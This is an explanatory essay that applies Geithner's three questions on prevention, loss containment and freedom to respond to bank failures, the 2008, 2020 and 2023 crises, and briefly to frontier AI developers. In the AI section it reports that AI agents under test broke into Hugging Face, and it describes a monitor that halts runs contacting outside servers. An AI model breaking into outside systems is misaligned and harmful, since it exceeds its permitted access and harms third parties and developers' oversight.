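# Prevention, loss containment and post-failure response in AI incidents and systemic risk

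## Why preventing failures is only part of safety

Banks and software fail, and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to have failures too. Most safety work in these fields aims to prevent failures through inspections, tests and rules about what a firm may do. Prevention does not address what happens when something goes wrong anyway. A system that fails less often than before is safer if the remaining failures are no worse than the old ones and people can still deal with them. If the remaining failures are much larger, or if nobody has the means or permission to stop them, the system may be more dangerous than it was when it failed more often.

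Timothy Geithner, who was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York during the 2008 financial crisis and US Treasury Secretary from 2009 to 2013, compared financial safety to public health in *Are We Safe Yet?* (Geithner, 2016). He wrote that public health depends on prevention, such as immunizations, nutrition and checkups, and also on treatment, such as hospitals, surgery and emergency care. He asked three questions about finance, one about prevention and two about treatment, which he split into two parts.

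Vaccination makes people less likely to fall ill and to infect each other. This corresponds to reducing a system's **underlying fragility**, which is how likely it is to fail and to pass failure on, given its structure before anything goes wrong. A hospital with free beds and a stocked pharmacy keeps an illness from getting worse as part of its daily work, without special permission. This corresponds to **loss containment**, the capacity to keep a failure that has begun from growing. Sometimes a surgeon must operate immediately on an unconscious patient who cannot consent, which requires a rule that permits it as well as skill and instruments. This corresponds to **freedom to respond**, the authority, tools and practical room to take exceptional measures once prevention and ordinary containment have failed.

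Geithner judged in 2016 that the US economy had become less vulnerable to a modest crisis but more vulnerable to an extreme one. The same three questions apply outside the US, and the Brookings commentary *Global financial resilience in a time of uncertainty* proposed them for Asia and the world economy.

### The quiet years before 2008

US banking is the best-known example of why the number of failures is a poor measure of safety. From June 2004 to February 2007, none of the more than 7,000 American banks failed. According to Brookings' *When no banks are failing, you've got a silent canary*, those 32 months were the longest stretch without a failure since 1933. The next longest lasted 20 months and ended in 1946.

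Officials took the calm as a sign that the financial system was healthy. On February 28, 2006, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures American bank deposits and winds up failed banks, announced record bank profits and its longest span without assisting a failing institution, in *Bank and Thrift Earnings Set Fifth Consecutive Record in 2005* (2006). The same day, in *Risk Management Challenges in the U.S. Financial System*, Geithner (2006) said that recent changes let the system absorb more kinds of shock but had not ended markets' tendency toward mania and panic. That September, in *Hedge Funds and Derivatives and Their Implications for the Financial System*, Geithner (2006) explained that banks estimated future losses from past returns, so a run of good years produced low estimates whether or not the danger had passed. In another speech, Geithner cited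 an older argument by Jerry Corrigan, a former head of the New York Fed, that financial innovation might make shocks less frequent but, in some circumstances, more damaging.

The crisis came soon afterwards. Between 2008 and 2013 almost 500 banks failed, costing the deposit insurance fund about $73 billion, according to the FDIC's history of the period. In his farewell speech, printed as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *FDIC Chair Discusses Three Financial Crises and Lessons for the Future*, an FDIC chairman who had joined the agency's board in 2005 said the tranquility of that time "masked an enormous increase in risk-taking". Subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit, rose from 8.2 percent of new mortgages in 2003 to 23.5 percent in 2006. The housing boom made the system fragile while keeping the count of bank failures at zero. As long as house prices climbed, a borrower who could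 not pay could usually refinance, so bad loans left little trace in the figures for defaults and none in those for bank failures.

A count of bank failures is best treated as weak evidence of either safety or danger, partly because it ignores their size. Eight US banks failed in 2017 and only five in 2023, according to Bankrate's *List of failed banks*, but the five included the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in the country's history. The Brookings commentary on the silent canary goes too far in concluding that some banks in a competitive market must fail, and that if none do, everyone is misjudging risk. Most of the other long quiet stretches fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when federal law kept banks from operating effectively across several states, and no collapse like that of 2008 followed them.

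### How a bank works

A bank takes in money that its customers can withdraw at short notice and lends it out for years, for instance as mortgages. Farag, Harland and Nixon, in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a primer for the Bank of England, describe this "maturity transformation" as an inherent part of the business. The bank also has capital, which comes from shareholders and past profits. Capital is the part of the bank's funding that it does not have to repay, so losses fall on it first. Bankers speak of "holding" capital, but they mean this funding, not cash set aside. A bank can cover the losses it expects through the interest it charges, and it needs capital for the losses it does not expect. For example, a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default can break even by charging a little over 5 percent interest.

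An invented example shows the two ways a bank can fail. Suppose it has £10 in cash and £90 in loans, funded by £92 of deposits and £8 of capital. If £5 of the loans unexpectedly go bad, capital falls to £3 and every depositor's money is still safe. If £9 go bad, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

A bank can also fail when every loan is sound. If depositors ask for £30 on one day, the bank pays out its £10 in cash and must raise the other £20 by selling loans. Buyers know it is in a hurry and offer two thirds of what the loans are worth, so it must sell loans worth £30 to get £20. The £10 loss is more than its capital, so the bank, which had been solvent, is insolvent by the end of the day. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw therefore does best to withdraw first. The resulting rush to withdraw is called a run, and it can start from a rumour as well as from a real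 loss.

More capital and steadier funding make this bank less fragile by increasing the size of the shock it can withstand. They don't affect what others can do for it, or for neighbouring banks, after it fails.

### How one failure becomes many

The failure of a single bank hurts its shareholders and sometimes its customers. **Systemic risk** is the risk that one failure spreads until it impairs services on which a whole economy or society depends. In the autumn of 2008, the markets in which banks and companies borrow for short periods nearly froze, and the United States lost 8.8 million jobs in the recession that accompanied the crisis. Systemic risk also exists outside finance. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

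Hendricks's *Defining Systemic Risk* offers two definitions. The first is the risk of an event that destroys confidence in a large part of the financial system and is serious enough to hurt the real economy. The second is the risk that the system moves from one equilibrium to a much worse one, with feedback that makes the move hard to reverse. The second definition helps explain why panics don't stop on their own. When a bank sells assets in a hurry, their price falls. Other banks that own the same assets then look insolvent, so their creditors withdraw their money and those banks have to sell too.

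**Contagion** is the spread of failure from one institution or system to others, through links or shared weaknesses. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with over $200 billion in assets, closed on Friday, March 10, 2023. The prospect that its uninsured depositors would lose money alarmed people with uninsured deposits elsewhere, and Signature Bank of New York had closed too by Sunday. According to Farag and colleagues, one bank's failure worries depositors at other banks because those banks may have lent to the failed one or may hold similar loans. Geithner put less weight on direct links between firms. In his account, contagion is driven by a rise in the perceived risk that many firms could fail.

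A **common cause** is one condition that weakens several safeguards at once, so their failures are not independent. Capital and access to funding had looked like separate protections in American finance, but falling house prices weakened both. The fall caused mortgage losses that reduced capital. It also made it hard to value the mortgage securities that firms pledged as collateral for short-term borrowing, so lenders withdrew. A common cause affects any estimate of risk. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in a hundred trials fail together once in ten thousand, but if a single condition disables both, they fail together about as often as that condition occurs. In contagion, one failure causes the next. Safeguards with a common cause can all fail before any of them has affected another, although contagion and common causes often occur together.

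**Moral hazard** is the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear part of the loss. In 2008 the US authorities supported the largest banks while they were still open, and those banks' uninsured depositors lost nothing. Small banks had to close, and some of their uninsured depositors lost money. A company treasurer who remembered this had good reason to leave cash at a giant bank without asking what the bank did with it. In 2006 Geithner had said that policies that reduce the risk of failure weaken each firm's incentive to insure itself. Regulators impose capital requirements partly to offset that effect.

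### The corresponding terms for AI

A **frontier AI developer**, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies publish **safety frameworks**, policies that set the safeguards required for models with particular capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" capability levels in fields such as cybersecurity and ties safeguards to each.

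An **AI incident** is an event in which developing, testing or using an AI system causes harm or unauthorised action. It does not have to involve a customer or a product on sale. For example, OpenAI said that in July 2026 AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models for others.

Banking terms only partly fit AI. An AI developer has no depositors, so nothing in its business corresponds exactly to a bank run. The three questions apply to AI more easily than the banking mechanisms do, because they concern only how likely failure is, what stops it from growing, and who may act if it grows anyway.

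### Where containment ends and response begins

The last two of these questions are the easiest to confuse because both concern what happens after a failure. Containment is capacity that is already in place and that people use routinely. Deposit insurance, for example, pays customers of a failed bank without any debate about whether it should. Spending on unemployment benefits rises in a recession because more people qualify, and this cushions the fall in demand. Interest rate cuts are also containment, because although a central bank has to decide on them, setting rates is its regular work. In an AI company, a monitor that halts a test run whenever the model contacts an outside server is containment.

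Such capacity can run out. The FDIC's insurance fund held $52.8 billion in March 2008, a record at the time, but by the end of 2009 its balance was minus $20.9 billion on an accounting basis.

Responding to a failure requires exceptional measures, which someone must have the authority to take. US law on failed banks is an unusually clear example. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, even if depositors above the insured limit lose money. The systemic risk exception, enacted in 1991, lets it depart from that rule, but the procedure is deliberately demanding. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each vote for the exception, and the Treasury Secretary then decides in consultation with the President. They must find that following the rule would have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions and financial stability"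 and that help would avoid or reduce them. The government first invoked the exception in 2008, and the FDIC used it to guarantee debt that eventually came to more than $600 billion.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC at first planned to follow the normal rule, paying out insured deposits and giving other depositors access to part of their money. After the run spread, the authorities invoked the exception for that bank and for Signature and protected all depositors. First Republic Bank failed on May 1, with 70 percent of its deposits uninsured, and the FDIC handled it through its ordinary processes. This does not prove that ordinary processes would have been enough in March, because the exceptional measures had calmed depositors by May, according to the FDIC chairman's account on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

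An action can be counted as a response if someone has to set aside the normal rule to take it. By this test, an AI company is responding when it withdraws a model from paying customers in an emergency, and so is a government that orders the withdrawal, if it has the legal power to do so.

The border is not sharp, however. A central bank acts as **lender of last resort** when it lends in a panic to solvent institutions that can't borrow elsewhere. The Federal Reserve does this partly through its discount window, where banks can borrow to cover temporary shortages whether or not there is a crisis. The window is therefore containment by the test above, but Geithner discusses it among the emergency powers.

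Emergency measures can also become standing rules. In the autumn of 2008, the United States raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 as part of its emergency response. Congress later made the higher limit permanent, so a customer with $200,000 in a failed bank now gets all of it back. Before the crisis, only half of it would have been insured.

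## Geithner's three questions about financial crises

Congress kept the higher limit on deposit insurance, but it let many of the other emergency measures lapse, withdrew them or put new limits on them. Geithner thought these changes were dangerous. He explained why in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on October 8, 2016, and his three questions come from that lecture. *Foreign Affairs* printed an adapted version that December, and the IMF published the lecture as *Are We Safer?* (Geithner, 2017).

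### How a run becomes a panic

A bank can fail without setting off a panic. Geithner traced panics to uncertainty about who will bear a loss. When investors expect large losses on a type of asset, such as mortgages, and cannot tell which firms will bear them, they cut lending to many firms, including sound ones. The hurried sales that follow push down prices until a large part of the financial system looks insolvent, and lenders withdraw from that part too.

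In *Stress for Success*, a review of Geithner's memoir, Gorton (2015) explains why low prices, which normally attract buyers, do not do so in a panic. Buyers suspect that sellers know something bad about the assets, and no private investors are rich enough to buy the assets of an entire banking system. Before the Federal Reserve existed, American banks got through panics by refusing to pay out cash, so they did not have to sell. The firms at the centre of the 2008 crisis did not have that option.

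Many of those firms had borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a firm sells securities and promises to buy them back soon after. The lender advances less than the securities are worth, and traders call the difference a haircut. At a 5 percent haircut, a firm with $5 of its own money can hold $100 of bonds. If lenders raise the haircut to 10 percent, the same $5 supports only $50 of bonds, so the firm must sell half of them even though no borrower has defaulted. Gorton dates the start of the crisis to August 9, 2007, when repo haircuts began to rise. Firms under this pressure sold their best assets first because those fetched the most, so prices fell even for top-rated securities backed by credit card debt, car loans and student loans.

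When asset prices collapse in a crisis, it is hard to tell which firms are insolvent. In a passage of his memoir that Gorton quotes, Geithner imagined a security that sold for $100 a month ago, would sell for less than $30 today and might be worth $89 in five years. A firm that owes $80 against that security is insolvent at today's price but would be solvent at $89.

The events of September 2008 fit this account. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt, announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar. Savers treat money market funds as cash, and within a week investors had pulled $230 billion out of them. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, pointed out in an address printed in the IMF's *Contagion Risk* (2016) that the fund's own investors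 eventually lost less than a penny on the dollar, and that the run reached funds with no significant stake in Lehman. He added that no financial institution failed because of its links to Lehman. That last fact is weaker evidence, because the government was by then supporting much of the system, and nobody can observe how many linked firms would have failed without that support.

### How fragile the system was in 2016

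Geithner found less "dry tinder", his phrase for short-term debts that creditors can call in at once, than in 2008. Deposits made up 86 percent of US banks' liabilities, up from 72 percent. Insured deposits are steadier than other short-term funding, but the 86 percent also included deposits above the insured limit, which depositors could still rush to withdraw. The Federal Reserve estimated that runnable liabilities across the whole financial system had fallen by an amount equal to roughly 20 percent of gross domestic product.

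Some of that improvement was already reversing. Scott estimates that short-term funding vulnerable to runs fell from $9.6 trillion in 2008 to $6.7 trillion in 2012, then rose to $8 trillion in 2016. About two thirds of it was outside banks, mainly in money market funds and securities dealers.

Banks also had much more capital. They had raised about $500 billion in common stock since the end of 2008, bringing their total equity to about $1.7 trillion, and regulators required five to ten times as much capital as before the crisis. Before 2008, limits on borrowing had applied only to banks and their affiliates, which supplied about 40 percent of credit to households and companies. By 2016 the limits also applied to the largest investment banks. Geithner thought the major banks could probably keep operating after losses worse than those of the Great Depression.

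Geithner doubted how much these figures proved. The new requirements looked large next to the losses of 2008, but those losses would have been much larger if the government had responded less forcefully. Strict rules for banks also push lending towards firms the rules don't cover, where a panic is harder to stop. And in the decades before the Great Depression, American banks held far more capital than modern ones, yet the country suffered repeated banking panics. Those panics came before deposit insurance and the modern Federal Reserve, so they show only that capital alone does not prevent runs.

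The evidence from share prices was less favourable. Sarin and Summers (2016), in *Have big banks gotten safer?*, examined the six largest US financial institutions along with foreign and mid-sized American ones. A bank that borrows less should have steadier shares, because a given loss is a smaller fraction of its capital. They found no evidence that markets regarded banks as safer than before the crisis, and the shares seemed to have become more volatile. This suggests that extra capital had improved safety by less than the regulatory ratios implied. It does not overturn Geithner's figures, since share prices measure the risk to shareholders, who lose money long before depositors or other creditors do. Adair Turner, chairman of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, was more optimistic. Appearing with Geithner in Chicago Booth's *Can We Handle the Next Financial Crisis?*, he said that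 a sudden crisis like that of 2008 had become much less probable, mainly because of the higher capital requirements.

### How much room governments had to limit a crisis

Geithner judged that the US government had less room in 2016 than before 2008 to cushion a crisis with spending and tax cuts, and the Federal Reserve had less room to cut interest rates. Federal debt had risen from roughly 35 percent of GDP to 75 percent, mostly because of lower tax revenue and spending that rises automatically in a recession. The bank rescues did not cause the increase, since they ended with a modest profit for the public.

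Even in mild recessions, the Federal Reserve had typically cut interest rates by three to five percentage points. It had room to do so in 2007, when short-term rates were about 5 percent, but not in 2016, when rates were close to zero. Some foreign central banks had tried pushing rates below zero, but Geithner did not find the results promising.

The figure for interest rates is better evidence than the figure for debt. A rate near zero leaves little room for ordinary cuts. A debt of 75 percent of GDP does not show how much more investors would lend, and Geithner himself noted that long-term government borrowing costs had fallen to record lows, which made extra debt cheaper to carry. His worry about fiscal policy was partly political. With so little left for the Federal Reserve to do, the response would depend mostly on elected politicians, who might refuse to spend or agree too late.

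The Brookings commentary on global financial resilience agreed that limited room for policy was a larger risk than weak regulation, and added that Geithner had underplayed dangers from outside the United States. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, was less pessimistic about policy room. He said in MPR News' *Intelligence Squared debate* (2019) that monetary and fiscal policy had "just about as much room" as before the crisis. That room changes with interest rates and budgets, so Geithner's figures describe the position in 2016, before the 2020 crisis tested how much room there was.

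### Bagehot's rule and its limits

The oldest emergency power of a central bank is to lend. The classic rule comes from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist, who wrote in *Lombard Street* (1873) that in a panic the central bank should lend freely, against good collateral, at a high rate of interest. Lending freely removes the reason to run, because creditors who know that a firm can get cash do not need to withdraw their money before others do. Collateral protects the central bank, which can sell it if the borrower does not repay. The high rate discourages firms from borrowing when they could manage without help.

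Later writers often add to Bagehot's rule that the borrower must be solvent. Paul Tucker, then at the Bank of England, included this condition in his paraphrase of Bagehot, which is quoted in Money and Banking's *A note on the lender of last resort*. In *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis*, Geithner (2019) replied that Bagehot never explicitly said so, and that nobody can establish who is solvent in a crisis. Estimates of Lehman's net worth when it failed range from $13 billion to as low as negative $200 billion.

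Geithner accepted Bagehot's rule but thought lending alone could not end a severe panic. Like private lenders, a central bank applies a haircut to collateral, which means it lends less than the collateral's market value. Suppose a firm owes $95 and owns securities that now sell for $100. With a haircut of 20 percent, the central bank can lend it $80. The creditors who are owed the other $15 know the loan will not cover them, so they still have a reason to withdraw their money. If prices then fall by a tenth, the central bank can lend only $72. A government guarantee of the whole $95 would remove the creditors' reason to run. A loan also cannot replace capital the firm has already lost, because the loan has to be repaid.

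Lending also came too late and reached too few firms. Gorton calls Bagehot's rule "passive and incomplete", partly because the central bank has to wait for banks to ask, which they are reluctant to do because depositors and investors may take it as a sign of weakness. The Federal Reserve partly solved this in December 2007 by auctioning loans to many banks at once and keeping the borrowers' names secret. Lending to firms other than banks was harder. Banks made up slightly less than half of the American financial system in 2007, and the Federal Reserve could lend to other firms only in "unusual and exigent circumstances", when those firms could not borrow elsewhere. It had not used that power since the 1930s.

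The best evidence for Geithner's view comes from the autumn of 2008. The night before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve widened the range of collateral it would accept from investment banks, but confidence in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley kept falling. A week later they became bank holding companies, which brought them more visibly under the Federal Reserve's protection, and both raised private capital. According to Geithner, they remained close to failure until the Treasury invested public money in them and the FDIC guaranteed their new debt. The episode shows that generous lending was not enough, but it doesn't show which of these last two measures mattered more, because they came at about the same time.

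The Federal Reserve's decision to let Lehman fail is more disputed. In March 2008 it had helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a smaller investment bank than Lehman, by taking on $30 billion of Bear Stearns's assets. In September it lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and the government's total commitment to AIG later reached $185 billion. Geithner, who took part in all three decisions, maintained that Lehman had no willing buyer and too little good collateral for a loan large enough to save it. Central Banking's *Lender of last resort is not enough, says Geithner* reports that he later dismissed as "magical thinking" the idea that more generous lending would have worked. Scott thought that Lehman did have enough collateral, and cited reports that Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, did not want to become known as "Mr. Bailout".

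The disagreement matters for the third question. If Geithner was right, the authorities lacked the necessary powers. If Scott was right, they had enough power to act and chose not to, so more powers would not have helped. The wide range of estimates for Lehman's assets makes it unlikely that anyone will settle the matter.

### What Congress changed after 2008

Geithner concluded from this experience that a government must be able to do four things in a panic: lend wherever large amounts of runnable debt exist, guarantee the debts of the most important firms, put capital into those firms, and wind down large firms that fail. After the crisis, Congress narrowed the first three powers and widened the fourth, mostly through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a broad reform of American financial regulation. The table summarises the changes as Geithner and Scott describe them.

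| Power | Use in the 2008 crisis | Position after the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Lending outside banking | The Federal Reserve lent to AIG, to securities dealers and to help the sale of Bear Stearns | It may lend only to solvent firms, through a programme open to a broad class of them, with the Treasury Secretary's approval |
| Guaranteeing debts | The FDIC guaranteed new bank debt, and the Treasury guaranteed money market funds | The FDIC needs authorisation from Congress, and the Treasury can no longer use the fund that backed its guarantee |
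| Adding capital | The Treasury invested about $205 billion in banks | Its authority to make new investments expired in 2010 |
| Winding down failing firms | The FDIC could do this only for banks | The FDIC can also do it for other large financial firms |

The effect of some limits on Federal Reserve lending depends on how officials interpret them. The Federal Reserve's own regulation requires at least five firms to be eligible for any lending programme. Scott argued that if this means five firms must be in trouble when the first loan is made, the Federal Reserve has to let a run spread before it can act. If it means only that five firms might later qualify, the limit hardly matters, although critics would accuse the Federal Reserve of evading the law. The reporting rules could do more direct harm. The Federal Reserve must give congressional leaders the details of each loan to a non-bank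 within seven days, so a firm that fears a leak may delay borrowing until it is too late.

Other countries have some of the same restrictions. The Bank of England also needs the British Treasury's approval for emergency loans, but the Treasury can order such a loan and then bears any loss on it. According to Scott, Geithner himself had proposed the American approval rule, but he did not mention it in his lecture. Scott guessed that Geithner had wanted to protect the Federal Reserve from something stricter.

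Some of the people who might have to use these powers were less worried. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the crisis, and Jerome Powell, then one of its governors, said they could accept the restrictions on lending. Scott discounted their statements, arguing that central bankers who call themselves weak may frighten markets and invite Congress to restrict them further. That is plausible, but the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any reassurance from an official. Bernanke's and Powell's comments also concerned lending, whereas Geithner's main complaint was about guarantees and capital. *Guarantor of Last Resort*, an article in the Texas Law Review, proposed filling part of that gap by giving the Treasury Secretary a standing power to issue emergency guarantees.

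### When creditors bear the losses

The one power that Congress widened, the FDIC's authority to wind down large firms, has a drawback. The FDIC is supposed to make a failed firm's creditors, other than depositors, bear the losses. It writes off enough of what they are owed to cover a cautious estimate of those losses, so that the firm has enough capital to be sold. Taxpayers pay nothing, and investors have a reason to be careful about whom they lend to.

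Geithner thought this a promising way to handle one firm that fails for its own reasons, such as a massive fraud or an oversized bet. Such a failure tells creditors of other firms little about their own position, so they have no reason to withdraw. But if many firms own the same assets and those assets are losing value, creditors who see others take losses at one firm expect the same treatment at the next and withdraw while they can. In September 2008, creditors of Lehman and Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, lost money, and the run on other firms accelerated.

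The FDIC designed its procedure with this danger in mind. It imposes the losses on the parent company but keeps open the parent's banks and dealers, which do nearly all of the short-term borrowing. Geithner called the design elegant. Scott expected short-term lenders to run anyway, on the principle of "better safe than sorry". No large firm had gone through the procedure, so neither of them had an example to support his view.

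Sparing creditors does not reliably calm a panic either. The 2008 crisis also grew worse after the government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and lent to AIG, although these steps prevented defaults. Investors had thought these firms were among the safest in the world, so the need to rescue them made investors doubt every other firm. Geithner's answer was to combine the two approaches. If the government could guarantee the core of the system, it could let weak firms fail and their creditors lose money without starting a wider run.

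Officials would still have to judge which kind of crisis they were facing, and the two look alike early on. Geithner admitted that officials may not know how fragile the system is until a run is under way. Protecting creditors when only one firm is in trouble rewards careless lending, but imposing losses on them when the whole system is weak may turn one firm's failure into a collapse of the system.

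### Safer in a modest crisis, more exposed in an extreme one

Geithner was defending powers he had used. At the New York Fed he helped decide what to do about Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG, and he was Treasury Secretary while the government held its stakes in the banks. His own decisions look better in an account where the authorities did what the law allowed and needed more authority than they had. Scott had not made those decisions and doubted the official story about Lehman, but he agreed that Congress had weakened the government's ability to stop a panic.

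The timing of events in 2008 supports them both. Staff at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had drafted emergency legislation over the summer, but Congress was not ready to act on it. Congress did not pass the law that let the Treasury put capital into banks until October 3, eighteen days after Lehman's bankruptcy. By then AIG had needed its loan, the run on money market funds had begun and Washington Mutual had failed. The blog post *Tim Geithner's Per Jacobsson Lecture* (2016) recounts Geithner's remark that a town does not call a council meeting to decide whether to send fire engines to a burning house.

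From his answers to the three questions, Geithner concluded that the reforms had made the country safer in a modest crisis but that an extreme one would do more damage. In a modest crisis, banks can absorb most of the losses from their own capital, and the FDIC can wind down the few firms that fail. The reforms had improved both. In an extreme crisis, losses exceed what capital can absorb. The Federal Reserve would then have little room to cut rates, and officials would have to ask Congress, while the run was spreading, for the power to guarantee debts and recapitalise banks. In his 2019 essay, Geithner wrote that the higher capital requirements should make such a crisis less likely.

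## What later financial crises showed

Countries have entered financial crises with very different interest rates and debt levels, so economists can test Geithner's claim that having room to cut rates and borrow limits the damage. The crises of 2020 and 2023 came after his lecture and tested the emergency powers he thought too weak.

### Did countries with more room lose less?

Norway and Japan both had severe banking trouble in the 1990s. Norway's output dipped briefly and then grew fast, while Japan's growth slowed for years. Norway entered its crisis with an interest rate close to 10 percent and a state that owned more than it owed. When Japan's crisis became severe in 1997, its rates were already near zero and its debt ratio was among the highest in the world. *Why Some Times Are Different* (Romer and Romer, 2017) examines whether this pattern holds across 24 advanced economies.

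Romer and Romer graded each country's financial distress from 0 to 15, using the twice-yearly reports of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. A grade of 7 means a moderate crisis, in which financial trouble is central to the economic outlook and the government is probably taking emergency action. Nineteen episodes up to 2012 were graded 7 or higher.

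They counted a country as having monetary room if its central bank's interest rate was above 1.25 percent at the end of the previous half-year. They measured fiscal room by gross government debt as a share of GDP in the previous calendar year. They measured room before the distress because governments usually spend more in worse recessions, so comparing actual spending could make it look as if the spending had caused the damage.

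Their method lets the effect of a crisis depend on room. In simplified form:

change in output = distress × (β + δ × room)

For interest rates, room is 1 if a country has it and 0 if it doesn't. β is then the effect of each step of distress on a country with no room, and δ is how much room changes that effect. Romer and Romer estimated β and δ separately for each half-year up to five years after the distress, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them at once. The table gives the largest fall in GDP after distress of 7. For debt, "with room" means owing about 27 percent of GDP and "without room" means owing about 96 percent.

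| Kind of room | Fall in GDP with room | Fall in GDP without room |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 3.0 percent | 9.5 percent |
| Government debt | 1.4 percent | 8.1 percent |
| Both | Less than 1 percent | Almost 10 percent |
| Interest rates, leaving out Japan | 3.0 percent | 12.3 percent |
| Government debt, leaving out Greece | 2.8 percent | 5.7 percent |

Governments also behaved as Geithner would have expected. After a moderate crisis, low-debt countries loosened their budgets by up to 3.5 percent of GDP, beyond the automatic effects of the recession, while high-debt countries tightened theirs by up to 4.1 percent. After two and a half years, a distress score of 7 had fallen to 1.8 in countries with both kinds of room to act, but only to 4.4 in countries with neither.

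These differences are large, but room may not have caused them. As Romer and Romer acknowledged, a low-debt country may also have a more effective government or better financial regulation, and either would soften a crisis. Falling output can cause financial distress as well as result from it. The cases are also only partly independent. Four of the six worst aftermaths came after 2008 in Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, which shared a currency, a central bank and budget rules. Without Greece, the gap between low-debt and high-debt countries shrinks by more than half and is statistically significant only in the short run. Much of the variation also has other causes. When Romer and Romer added room to their forecasts of output, the variance of the errors after five years fell by 30 percent.

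Even if debt does matter, high-debt governments may be unable to borrow or may choose not to. Romer and Romer (2019), in *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises*, extended the sample to 30 countries and read political reports on 22 severe episodes. They judged that policymakers' ideas had mattered more than access to lenders in roughly half the cases of austerity after a crisis. Britain and Austria, for example, chose austerity, while investors forced it on Spain and Italy.

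Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, thought this might overstate the role of choice. In a comment printed with the Romer and Romer study, he pointed out that nobody can measure investors' worries exactly, so a statistical analysis will attribute some of the effect of those worries to debt itself. He also gave evidence that choice mattered, noting that Germany, France and the Netherlands tightened their budgets about as much as the euro zone as a whole, although investors showed little fear of lending to them. Phillip Swagel, another commentator, suggested that cautious policymakers may see risks that the regressions miss. A debt ratio is therefore an imperfect measure of fiscal room, because it cannot separate how much a government can borrow from how much it is willing to.

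### The dash for cash in March 2020

In March 2020, as governments closed businesses to slow the spread of Covid-19, investors rushed to turn their assets into cash. They sold even US government bonds, which investors normally buy in a panic, and pulled money out of funds that lent to companies. American banks had entered the crisis with far more capital than in 2008, and the run did not begin with them. In a 2025 Bank of England paper, *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy*, Bush, Hüser and colleagues place market-based finance at the centre of the episode. Market-based finance is lending through funds and securities markets instead of banks, and Geithner had warned that strict bank rules would push lending there.

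The Federal Reserve had little room to cut interest rates in 2020. Its target was between 1.5 and 1.75 percent at the start of the year, so it could cut by only one and a half points before reaching zero. In earlier recessions it had typically cut by at least three points. Once rates reached zero, it relied on bond purchases and emergency lending.

| Date in 2020 | Measure |
|---|---|
| March 15 | The Federal Reserve cut its rate to nearly zero and promised to buy at least $700 billion of government and mortgage bonds |
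| March 17 | It announced programmes to buy companies' short-term debt and to lend to securities dealers |
| March 18 | It announced loans to banks that bought assets from money market funds |
| March 23 | It announced two programmes for corporate bonds and one for securities backed by consumer and business loans, and removed the limit on its bond purchases |
| March 27 | The President signed the CARES Act, a relief law of about $2 trillion |
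| April 9 | The Federal Reserve extended its lending to cities, states and mid-sized companies, with a total of up to $2.3 trillion |

The six lending programmes of March 17 to 23, 2020 needed the Treasury Secretary's approval under the Dodd-Frank rules, and he gave it within days. In 2008 the Federal Reserve had taken more than eight months to announce comparable help for dealers, money market funds, short-term company debt and loan-backed securities. The Federal Reserve was faster in 2020 partly because it could reuse those designs.

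The Treasury agreed to absorb the first losses on several of the programmes, initially promising about $50 billion. The CARES Act supplied up to $454 billion more. It also restored, until the end of 2020, the Treasury's power to guarantee money market funds and the FDIC's power to guarantee bank debt. Geithner had criticised the loss of both powers, but neither agency used its restored power.

Some of the programmes worked before they lent anything. Companies were able to sell bonds again soon after March 23, although the Federal Reserve did not start buying corporate debt until May 12. Investors were more willing to hold the bonds once they knew that the Federal Reserve was prepared to buy them. However, its large purchases of government bonds began at about the same time, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the promise alone.

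The CARES Act also shows how poorly a debt ratio predicts what a government will do. US gross government debt was above 100 percent of GDP, which by Romer and Romer's measure meant little fiscal room. Yet the Senate passed a package worth about a tenth of GDP by 96 to 0. The United States could borrow cheaply in its own currency. The public also did not blame banks for the pandemic, so helping the financial system was easier to defend than in 2008.

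### What made Silicon Valley Bank fragile

Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio showed no sign of trouble. It was 12 percent at the end of 2022, against an average of 10 percent at comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the official review of the failure. The danger was in the bank's deposits and bonds. More than half of its deposits came from companies backed by venture capital, and 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 percent at its peers. Start-ups raised record sums in 2021 and put the money in the bank, which roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The bank invested much of the money in government-backed mortgage bonds, many of which would not mature for ten years or more.

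Such bonds carry little risk of default, but their price falls when interest rates rise, because new bonds then pay more. The bonds that the bank intended to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each rise of one percentage point in interest rates reduced their value by about 6 percent, or between $5 billion and $6 billion on holdings of roughly $90 billion. Accounting rules let the bank record these bonds at their original cost, so the losses did not show in its capital ratio.

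The Federal Reserve (2023) called Silicon Valley Bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". The bank had removed its protection against rising rates, and it changed the assumptions in its risk models instead of reducing the risks those models showed. It also failed its own liquidity stress tests, yet supervisors rated its liquidity as strong from 2017 through 2021. They planned to lower its rating for interest rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished.

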